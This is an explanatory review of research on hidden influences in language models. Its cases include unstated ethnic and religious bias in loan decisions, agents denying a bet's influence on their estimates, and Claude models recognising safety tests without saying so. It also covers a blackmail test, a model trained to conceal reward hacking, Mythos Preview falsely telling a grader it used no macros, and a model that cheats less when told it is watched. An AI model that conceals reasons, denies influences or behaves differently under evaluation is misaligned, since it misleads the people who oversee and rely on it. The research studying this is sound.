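For each task, OpenAI's o3 read 30 varied applications and proposed factors that might sway a decision, without seeing any of the tested models' answers. For each factor, it wrote one instruction for strengthening the factor in an application and another for moving it the opposite way. GPT-4.1-mini then followed these instructions to produce two versions of each application. In one pair, a loan applicant was Caucasian in one version and African American in the other.

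Rewriting an input to vary one factor can change others too. In one pair of résumés meant to differ only in the prestige of the candidate's school, the Harvard version listed a bachelor's degree and the community-college version listed a two-year associate degree. A model that preferred the Harvard version might have preferred the higher degree. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for such problems in up to 100 pairs per factor, and dropped 235 of 556 factors as a result. Some flawed pairs probably remain, since only 80% of the GPT-5.2 ratings they checked were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale.

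The pipeline then drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications. For the remaining factors, it compares the model's decisions on the two versions and examines the reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped. A factor counts as unverbalized if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. A pair counts as citing the factor if the model cites it in response to either version.

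### McNemar's test

As with the planted hints, some decisions flip by chance. McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean one way more than chance would explain.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's religion. It makes the same decision on both versions in 900 pairs. In 65 of the other 100 it approves only the minority-religion version, and in 35 it approves only the majority-religion version. If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

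(b − c)² / (b + c)

which here is 30² / 100, or 9. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.3% of the time. The 900 unflipped pairs don't enter the test, but they do affect the size of the effect, which is 30 extra approvals in 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

A result this unlikely would normally count as significant. But testing dozens of factors will produce some such results by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. With 50 factors, the threshold is 0.1%, and this result would not meet it.

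### Religion and ethnicity in loan decisions

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the version it rejected and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the version it approved.

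The published effect and significance level imply roughly 350 flipped pairs across 2,500 applications. About 220 favoured the minority religion and about 130 the majority one. If the 130 were due to chance, chance probably produced about as many flips in the other direction, so religion caused only about 90 of the 220. The test can't identify which 90, because it measures an average effect and any single flip might have happened by chance.

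This also makes the 12.4% harder to interpret, because it is a share of all the flips, not only those that religion caused. It corresponds to about 43 pairs in which Claude cited religion. Religion caused about 90 flips, and Claude could have cited it in anywhere from none to nearly half of them, depending on how many of the 43 pairs were among those 90. A citation rate below 30% among all flipped pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a rate below 30% among the flips that the factor caused.

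The evidence of omission is stronger for ethnicity. Across 1,490 pairs, Claude approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the flips. These figures imply about 150 flips, 120 favouring minority applicants and 30 going the other way. Claude cited ethnicity in only two or three of the 150, so even on the most generous assumption, it did so in about 3% of the cases where ethnicity changed the outcome.

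One of these pairs involved a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude found the figure suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it called him African American, Claude described the income as strong and approved the loan. The study ran each version only once. Running both versions many times would show whether ethnicity changed this applicant's chances.

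Across all models and tasks, the search found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. The number of distinct biases is smaller than 52 because many are versions of the same factor, such as gender conveyed by a pronoun in one test and by a first name in another.

### Citing a fact, repeating it and dismissing it

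A chain of thought about a loan often starts by restating the application, including any mention of religion. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count this as citing religion, because the model hasn't given it as a reason for anything. But they do count a statement that religion is not a factor in the decision, because the model has explicitly considered whether religion matters.

Both choices can greatly change the result. For example, across 100 flipped pairs, the model might give religion as a reason in 10, dismiss it as irrelevant in 25, only repeat it in 40 and never mention it in 25.

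| What counts as citing religion | Rate | Unverbalized at the 30% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it as a reason | 10% | Yes |
| Giving it as a reason or dismissing it (the study's rule) | 35% | No |
| Any mention, including repetition | 75% | No |

The right counting rule depends on what the count is for. A model that copies out an applicant's religion has registered it, so 75% would be a valid and tighter lower bound on tracking. But that count would greatly overstate how often the model gave religion as a reason. A rationale that dismisses religion as irrelevant is also good evidence of tracking, but a reader who believed it would conclude that religion had no effect, which may be false.

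The study isn't fully consistent about whether dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it. Its definition counts dismissals as citations, but its discussion of the method's limits says the filter is too sensitive when Grok 4.1 Fast describes an applicant's heritage as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Under the study's definition, the filter was right to flag that remark. Counting dismissals affects how transparent Grok appears. The search found only one unverbalized bias for Grok in loan decisions and none in admissions, but more of its factors might have reached the final list if dismissals hadn't counted.

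In admissions, Grok often discussed race openly. It cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. For instance, it inferred from the name Shanice that an applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, and wrote that this added "diversity value". Arcuschin and colleagues dropped this factor for Grok at the first filter, before any paired test, though they say that the bias operates identically in the two models. Grok's chains of thought are good evidence that it tracked race, but they don't establish that race changed its decisions.

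### Checking the detector and the threshold

The detector, GPT-5-mini, classified whether each response cited a factor. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 100 responses by hand, and it matched their consensus on 84. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 between the detector and the consensus and 0.74 between the two researchers.

The published scores imply that GPT-5-mini made 13 false flags on the validation sample and missed 3 of 36 genuine citations, giving a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 80%. At that specificity, the flagged rate would be at least 20%, yet several of the reported biases have rates under 3%. GPT-5-mini must have made false flags far less often on those responses than on the validation sample, which the researchers had balanced to include both flagged and unflagged cases.

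Missed citations matter more than false flags when the claim, as here, is that models rarely mention something. In the religion case, GPT-5-mini would have had to miss nearly 60% of the citations for the true rate to exceed 30%, and nothing in the validation suggests that it missed so many.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on biases they had created. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias secretly in 40 tests and openly in another 40. The pipeline found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six secret biases because the detector flagged related words in ordinary financial reasoning.

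Changing the detector would probably make only a modest difference to the results. The researchers infer this from a sample of 100 responses, in which GPT-4.1-mini matched the human consensus on 90 and disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 8. They don't report rerunning the search with the other detector.

The study also examined the 30% threshold. Lowering it to 20% would remove 6% more combinations of factor and model at the first filter, and raising it to 40% would keep 5% more. A separate analysis of the hiring task reports that none of 460 significant combinations had a citation rate above 30% on the original résumés. But 460 is also the number that passed the first filter, which removes everything above 30%, so this result was guaranteed. The six biases that the study illustrates with examples are more informative. All six would survive a threshold of 20% among flipped pairs, but three of them,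 including Claude's religion bias, would not survive 10%.

### Why one correction doesn't fit every factor

Models openly cited most of the factors that o3 proposed. For 1,185 combinations of factor and model, Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often the model cited the factor in flipped pairs. In 55.5% of the combinations, the model cited the factor in more than half of the flipped pairs. In 25.3%, it cited the factor in a tenth of them or fewer. Few combinations fell in between, so an average rate would describe most of them poorly.

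The verbalization rate can also change with the task. In hiring, candidates with better English had a 21.5-point advantage, and the model cited their English in 79% of its responses. In loan decisions, good English gave applicants a 3.5-point advantage with Gemma 3 12B, which cited it in 1.0% of flipped pairs. An auditor who used the hiring rate to correct a count from lending would get a very wrong answer.

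Chance flips may explain some of this difference, since they make up a larger share of the total when a factor's effect is small. But they can't explain a rate of 1% on their own.

Rates measured with planted hints may not carry over to natural factors. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. To look for a similar advantage in loan decisions, they compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with a standard model built from the same base. They found three unverbalized biases in each. The comparison is small, but it gives no sign that reasoning training made the model more likely to mention natural factors.

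### Graders that could see who wrote the answer

Language models also judge other models' work, and the author's name can influence their decisions even though it is irrelevant. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4), a file of questions with four answers each and asked them to pick the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written every answer, but the file attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An agent that ignored the names would choose the answer under each name 25% of the time.

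Claude Code and Codex both preferred answers attributed to more capable models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. It also preferred Opus 3 to GPT-4o on general chat questions. Codex preferred GPT-4o on chat questions and treated the two equally on proofs. When Betley and colleagues asked the agents to rate the named models' capabilities, the ratings didn't match their choices between Opus 3 and GPT-4o. This suggests that the agents were not only using the names as a guide to quality, and that some of the preference was for their own company's model.

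Telling Claude Code and Codex to load only the question and answer columns removed the effect in both. A vaguer instruction to load whatever columns a fair assessment required removed it only in Claude Code.

A separate grader then checked what the agents had written to the user for any mention of a possible bias or of using the names to choose. It found neither in 250 runs per agent on each set of questions, although the names clearly affected the choices. Betley and colleagues didn't examine the chains of thought or the commands the agents ran, so this result applies only to the visible text.

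### Estimating how many answers were biased

As with the loan decisions, nobody can tell which choices the names changed. Betley and colleagues' method for other tasks in the study estimates how many runs were biased without identifying them. It assumes that every biased run gives the favoured outcome and that the rest behave as they would without the influence:

share biased = (favoured rate with the influence − favoured rate without it) / (1 − favoured rate without it)

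Claude Code's rate for Opus 3 on proofs was 37%. If the rate without influence is 25%, this calculation puts the share of biased choices at 0.12 / 0.75, or 16%. Each run contained ten choices, so if the biased ones were spread independently, more than four-fifths of the runs contained at least one. None of the accompanying messages mentioned the bias.

The method can also show that some denials must have been false. In a task called Donation Bet, a user asks for an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and says that an estimate above a certain threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause and one below it a donation to a bad cause. Other prompts swap the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should trigger the good donation half the time.

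Suppose 90 of 100 estimates fall on the good side, so the formula implies that 80 were biased. Of the 90 chains of thought, suppose 30 contain an admission of the influence, 20 mention a possible bias, 10 don't mention bias and 30 contain a denial of any influence. Betley and colleagues assign the 80 biased estimates in the way most favourable to the model, first to the admissions, then to the mentions, then to the chains that don't mention bias. These three groups account for only 60, so at least 20 of the denials must have been false.

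By this conservative method, a large share of the bias in Claude models came from runs in which the model denied it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often admitted the influence. In one run, an estimate below the threshold of 40 million spots would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its figure down until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. For closed models such as Claude, the grader read summaries of the reasoning. When the researchers checked the full text for Claude Opus 4.8, they found admissions even less often than in the summaries.

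A commenter on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, objected to *Value Leakage* that such a denial could equally reflect a lack of introspective access or concealment. Betley and colleagues also leave open whether Claude was dishonest or unaware of what it was doing. Either way, Claude's remarks about ignoring the bet show that it had registered the bet. Arcuschin and colleagues' rule would count those remarks as citing the bet, while Betley and colleagues classify them as denying its influence.

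## Claude Opus 4.6 and tests it recognised without saying so

In the experiments with hints, loan applications and author names, researchers inferred what a model had registered from changes in its decisions. This method works poorly for evaluation awareness, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. It's also hard to run the same scenario with the suspicion removed. So researchers at Anthropic looked for the suspicion in the numbers the model computes as it writes.

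Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they report using it on Claude Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down, and that Kyle is having an affair. The test is whether the model blackmails him. In one run Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned in its reasoning that this might be a test. But the tool's description of its internal state included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

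### From activation to text and back

Every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. Activations encode much of the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but a person can't read them.

A natural language autoencoder translates them with two modified copies of the same model. The *verbalizer* takes in one activation and writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The *reconstructor* takes in only that description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's attempt, training reduces the average, over many activations, of

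‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

After training, the autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where guessing the average activation every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The descriptions therefore leave out part of each activation, and that part could include a suspicion of being tested.

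### Why a readable description can be false

The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on descriptions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They gave Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to imagine what a language model reading them must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. This kept the later descriptions in plain English, but the verbalizer therefore started out imitating guesses about a model's thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

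They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain invented details. While Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, the verbalizer attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which didn't contain it. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check individual claims against the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and false claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several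 neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

Haiku could only check claims about the text, though, so it couldn't check a claim that the model suspects a test. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could draw conclusions that the target model didn't. Given an activation that encodes an engineer, an affair and a threatened shutdown, it might recognise a typical safety test and write that down, even if the target model hadn't recognised one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this extra inference as the most worrying way the method could fail.

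There is some evidence that the descriptions can be right about things the model hasn't written. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the descriptions mentioned it explicitly. The researchers then edited a description to replace the reward with a penalty, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at a single token. Opus 4.6 became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This suggests that the descriptions had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public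 interface.

In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated investigator then had to work out the hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, investigators with the autoencoder but without the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Those without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The autoencoder's descriptions can therefore reveal a concealed motive, although most of these investigations failed.

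### Counting awareness in a transcript

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token of a long transcript would take too much compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. A grader labelled each of the 50 descriptions separately as showing evaluation awareness or not, and the transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description did. A separate grader checked the transcript itself for stated awareness.

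Anthropic applied both graders to seven alignment tests and nine tests of ability. The internal rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. The stated rate exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Anthropic reports an internal rate of 16% and a stated rate of zero on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The internal rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% on real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

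If a model never says that it recognises a test, the lower bound on its awareness is zero, which is true but uninformative. With planted hints, researchers could estimate how often a model used a hint by dividing the number of mentions by the verbalization rate. With zero mentions, that calculation gives zero whatever the rate, so detecting the awareness in these tests requires a different kind of measurement.

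It is less clear what the 26% measures, because the researchers found it hard to design a grader that could separate descriptions of a test from descriptions of a task that merely looks like an exam. On SWE-bench, the grader flagged "Consistent with swebench task format" but not a description of the model methodically analysing code. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it flagged a reference to a "GPQA-style question" but not a guess that the question came from an Indian chemistry exam.

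That seems a sensible boundary, but a model can recognise a question's style without believing that it is being tested. If a student pasted a GPQA question into a real conversation, for example, the model might recognise the source without concluding that anyone was evaluating it. The flagged phrase from the blackmail test, "this is a safety evaluation context", is about the model's own situation, so it is much better evidence of such a belief. For the ability benchmarks, it is safer to treat the internal rate as a measure of how often the model registered a resemblance to a benchmark.

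### One flag in fifty

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, which leaves five or six disagreements. For a single description that is a good result. But the rule gives each transcript 50 chances to be flagged, so false flags accumulate, as they do when researchers sample several rationales per question. If the grader flags a share *p* of descriptions, independently of one another, it flags a transcript with probability

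1 − (1 − p)^50

The table gives this probability for several values of *p*, and for samples of 10 and 200 tokens as well.

| Share of descriptions flagged | 10 tokens sampled | 50 tokens sampled | 200 tokens sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |

A grader that wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions would therefore mark about three-quarters of ordinary transcripts as aware. The researchers ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, and it flagged two (4%), which rules out an error rate that high. If the errors were independent, a 4% rate would mean about one false flag in every 1,200 descriptions.

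However, the errors probably aren't independent. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so it was reasonable for the descriptions to mention evaluations even though nobody was testing the model. When errors cluster in a few conversations like these, they produce fewer falsely flagged transcripts than the table implies, because a transcript counts only once however many of its descriptions the grader flags. The Claude Code transcripts are better evidence about false flags than the 97% agreement is, because they test the whole procedure, including the rule and any details the verbalizer makes up.

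Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true floor could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an internal rate of 6% on some evaluation would be hard to distinguish from noise. The 26% on SWE-bench is well above that range, but the 16% on the destructive coding test is only just above it. The rate below 1% on claude.ai suggests that the floor is nearer the low end, at least for ordinary conversation.

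The any-of-50 rule, which requires only one flagged description, also conflicts with the researchers' own advice to trust a claim more when it recurs across tokens. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar practice there, in which consistent mentions of a concept across positions count as solid evidence even though the verbalizer may make things up. Requiring two or three flagged descriptions would remove many one-off fabrications, but it would also miss transcripts in which the model's suspicion was brief.

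### Moving the suspicion up and down

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believed about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the internal measure rose or fell accordingly.

Comparing evaluations with real use is one such check. Besides ordinary conversations, the researchers included real traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards, since such traffic can look a lot like an alignment test. The internal measure stayed low there too, which suggests that it isn't just a reaction to alarming subject matter. But benchmark questions differ from ordinary requests in many ways, and a verbalizer that recognised the benchmarks by itself would produce the same gap between evaluations and real use.

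The researchers also changed the model's internal state directly, by *steering*. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations should make the model more inclined to think it is in a test, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The internal measure rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it on all six evaluations they tried, including two question-and-answer benchmarks on which the model never stated any awareness of being tested.

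They then reanalysed transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, in which staff had used increasingly strong steering to reduce the model's awareness of being tested. On six of nine alignment tests, both stated and internal awareness were near zero from the start. On the other three, both fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

Here the prompt stays the same, so the look of a benchmark question can't explain the change. But the researchers added the steering signal at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The result is therefore good evidence that the verbalizer can detect a signal associated with testing, but weaker evidence that this signal caused the flags in unsteered runs.

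For the remaining check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. One GPQA question asked the model to identify a compound from laboratory readings and listed four lettered options. In the new version, someone who had just made the compound asked for help identifying it from four candidates and ended with "Thanks!" The internal measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The rewriting also removed the quiz format, so references to "GPQA-style" questions would probably have become rarer even if the model's beliefs had not changed.

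The checks have different weaknesses. If the verbalizer had only recognised quiz formats, steering would not have affected it, and an artefact of steering could not explain why ordinary traffic scored so low. Together, the checks are good evidence that the measure rises when the model is more inclined to think it is in a test.

These results don't establish how much awareness a given score represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being evaluated 20% of the time, and they call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. As the table shows, sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 could nearly triple a rate without any change in the model. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

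### The blackmail test, where the words revealed more

On the blackmail test, the internal measure found a lower rate of test recognition than Opus 4.6 stated in writing. The tool, which was meant to detect unstated recognition, failed to flag some transcripts in which the model wrote that it might be in a test.

Sampling explains part of this. The responses ran to several thousand tokens, and the model's remarks about being tested made up only a small part of them. If 20 tokens in a 4,000-token response were about being tested, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of those 20 only about 22% of the time.

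But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to the statements, and the descriptions of those tokens didn't express awareness either. The suspicion may have been in the part of the activation that the description leaves out, or in a layer that the autoencoder doesn't read. The choice of layer can matter a lot, since in the hidden-motive experiment an autoencoder for a later layer didn't produce the terms that gave the motive away. The model may also have written some of the statements without really suspecting a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the measure underestimated the model's awareness here, and leave the relationship between the two measures for future work.

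The autoencoder can miss a suspicion that the model has just stated, so it can also miss an unstated one. Scores of 5% or less on six evaluations are therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 mistook those tests for real use. Researchers could get a tighter lower bound by counting every transcript that either grader flagged, since each catches cases the other misses. That count would also include both graders' false positives, so they would need to check it separately on real traffic.

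A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the autoencoder. A model reading the whole transcript may connect clues that it hadn't connected while acting, so its answer could overstate what it had noticed at the time. And a model that wanted to deceive its evaluators could lie. They expect the verbalizer to be less prone to both problems, because it sees one activation at a time and its training rewards a full description, but they present the first advantage as speculation.

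### Claude models after Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also include a case from a transcript of Claude Mythos Preview's training. The instructions for a coding task prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut for automating steps. Mythos Preview used one anyway and wrote at the top of its script that it had used none. Its visible output didn't mention being graded, but the descriptions referred to a grader and treated the false statement as a way to mislead it.

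*Evaluation Awareness*, another third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's analyses of the model's internals found it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Comments stating this possibility were about 30% more common than for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed that increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, not to any large change in how it reasoned about being tested. A stated rate can evidently rise because a model's habits of expression have changed, even if it recognises tests no more often.

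Anthropic reported in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading were significant and "not always verbalized". Mythos 5's written reasoning was also somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon, which could make a grader more likely to overlook suspicions that the model does write down.

The next major figures came with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with stronger safeguards on Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it for evaluation awareness from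 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because a score of 6 or more requires a link between the awareness and a concrete choice. If a model recognised a test but the recognition had no apparent bearing on what it did, the transcript scored between 2 and 5 and wasn't counted. The 43% therefore estimates how often Mythos 5.2 *used* its awareness, and probably understates how often it tracked the test. Even as a measure of use, it relies on the judge's reading of the internal evidence. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. cheema also finds the reported prevalence unclear, because of confusing wording and incomplete results.

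A small experiment outside Anthropic did measure a change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single environment, and telling a model about a test doesn't show how often the model would have recognised one unaided. Still, the results suggest that the newer model acts on this information much more than its predecessor did, which makes unstated awareness a more serious problem when predicting its behaviour from tests.

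Anthropic now expects written reasoning to become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason the company's interpretability team has moved towards monitoring models' internal activity. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A newer model that mentions fewer tests could therefore still be noticing just as many.

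## Open-weight models: awareness, words and behaviour compared

Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters. Anyone can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, and researchers have used such models to measure three things separately: whether the model's activations contain a sign that it is being tested, whether its text mentions a test, and whether its behaviour changes.

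Most of this work relies on linear probes and steering. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights chosen so that the sum is high for one kind of text and low for another. If the probe also works on new text, the activation contains information that separates the two kinds, though the model may not use that information. *Steering* adds a pattern to the activations, and Anthropic's researchers used it to make Opus 4.6 more or less inclined to suspect a test. If steering changes the output, the pattern can cause that change, but adding it strongly may also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

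### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model's choice of answer is easier to study than a suspicion, because the model eventually reveals it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early they could tell which of four options a model would pick. They used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the much harder GPQA-Diamond. At points throughout each chain of thought, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

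- A probe predicted it from the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the option the model was leaning towards, or "N/A" if it saw no leaning.

Early in the reasoning on MMLU, the first two methods were far more accurate than Gemini. The best probe predicted R1's answer 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text, compared with about 25% for guessing. On GPQA, it was right 67.77% of the time for R1, and a similar probe was right 50.74% of the time for GPT-OSS.

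On one history question, the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. On MMLU, the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, which cut the generated text by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

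The mismatch between R1's text and its activations nearly disappeared on the harder questions. The paper's measure of this mismatch, which is zero when the probe and Gemini improve at the same rate, fell from 0.417 on MMLU to 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so harder questions don't always eliminate the mismatch.

The probe might have computed some answers itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, and it scored near chance. But any probe trained on random labels would score near chance on new questions, so this result is weak evidence. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model.

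Gemini was also instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which widened the gap. A reader who solved an easy question could often have predicted R1's answer. The gap therefore measures how late the text commits to an answer, and it doesn't imply deceit. *Reasoning Theater*, a web article on the study by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, says that "performative" reasoning only means a mismatch between the text and the internal state.

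The successful probe combined activations from all the tokens so far, weighting some more than others. A plain linear probe on single tokens reached only 31.85%, so the information may still be there when a linear probe fails.

### A signal that barely predicts the words

A suspicion of being tested has no final answer to check it against. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which found few stated suspicions in its six models, also built a linear probe for each of them. It used 16 pairs of prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in one and "You are talking to a real user" in the other. Apart from a choice of sign, the probe's direction *d* and the score for a new activation *a* are

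d = average of (activation on test wording − activation on real-use wording)

score = a · d

The researchers then used the probe to score prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark and real user requests from the WildChat collection. They report AUROC, the chance that a random MASK prompt scores higher than a random WildChat request, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. But the two sources also differ in topic, style and length, so the probe may have picked up those differences as well as signs of testing.

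Within MASK, models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the grader's was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models a random direction gave a correlation at least as high.

This is weaker evidence of a separation than it appears, because mentions were so rare. If a share *p* of outputs contains a mention, and the probe ranks every one of those outputs above all the others, the correlation is still only

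√(3p(1 − p))

The maximum is 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, where the grader flagged 5.3% of outputs, and 0.07 for Nemotron, where it flagged 0.17%. Qwen3-32B's 0.188 is about half its maximum, though a random direction reached 0.134. The probes clearly couldn't pick out the outputs that would mention a test, but there were too few mentions to show that the signal and the words are unrelated.

Steering with the same direction did change the words. The researchers steered four of the models, one layer at a time, at strengths up to the typical size of the activation.

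| Model | Outputs flagged without steering | Largest rise in mean score (0–3 scale) | Implied share flagged with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% | About 1.5 | 51–100% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.5% | About 0.7 | 26–77% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.4% | About 0.2 | 9–26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.0% | Irregular, with many empty outputs | Unclear |

The paper reports mean scores rather than the share of outputs flagged, so the last column gives a range for that share. Flagged outputs score 1 to 3 and the rest score 0, so the share lies between a third of the mean and the mean itself. The paper infers from a mean above 1 that the model states some awareness on every prompt, but a mean of 1.5 could come from half the outputs scoring 3 and the rest 0.

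So strong enough steering can make a model write about being tested. This doesn't show that its mentions of testing arise the same way when it isn't steered, or that the steered model believes what it writes.

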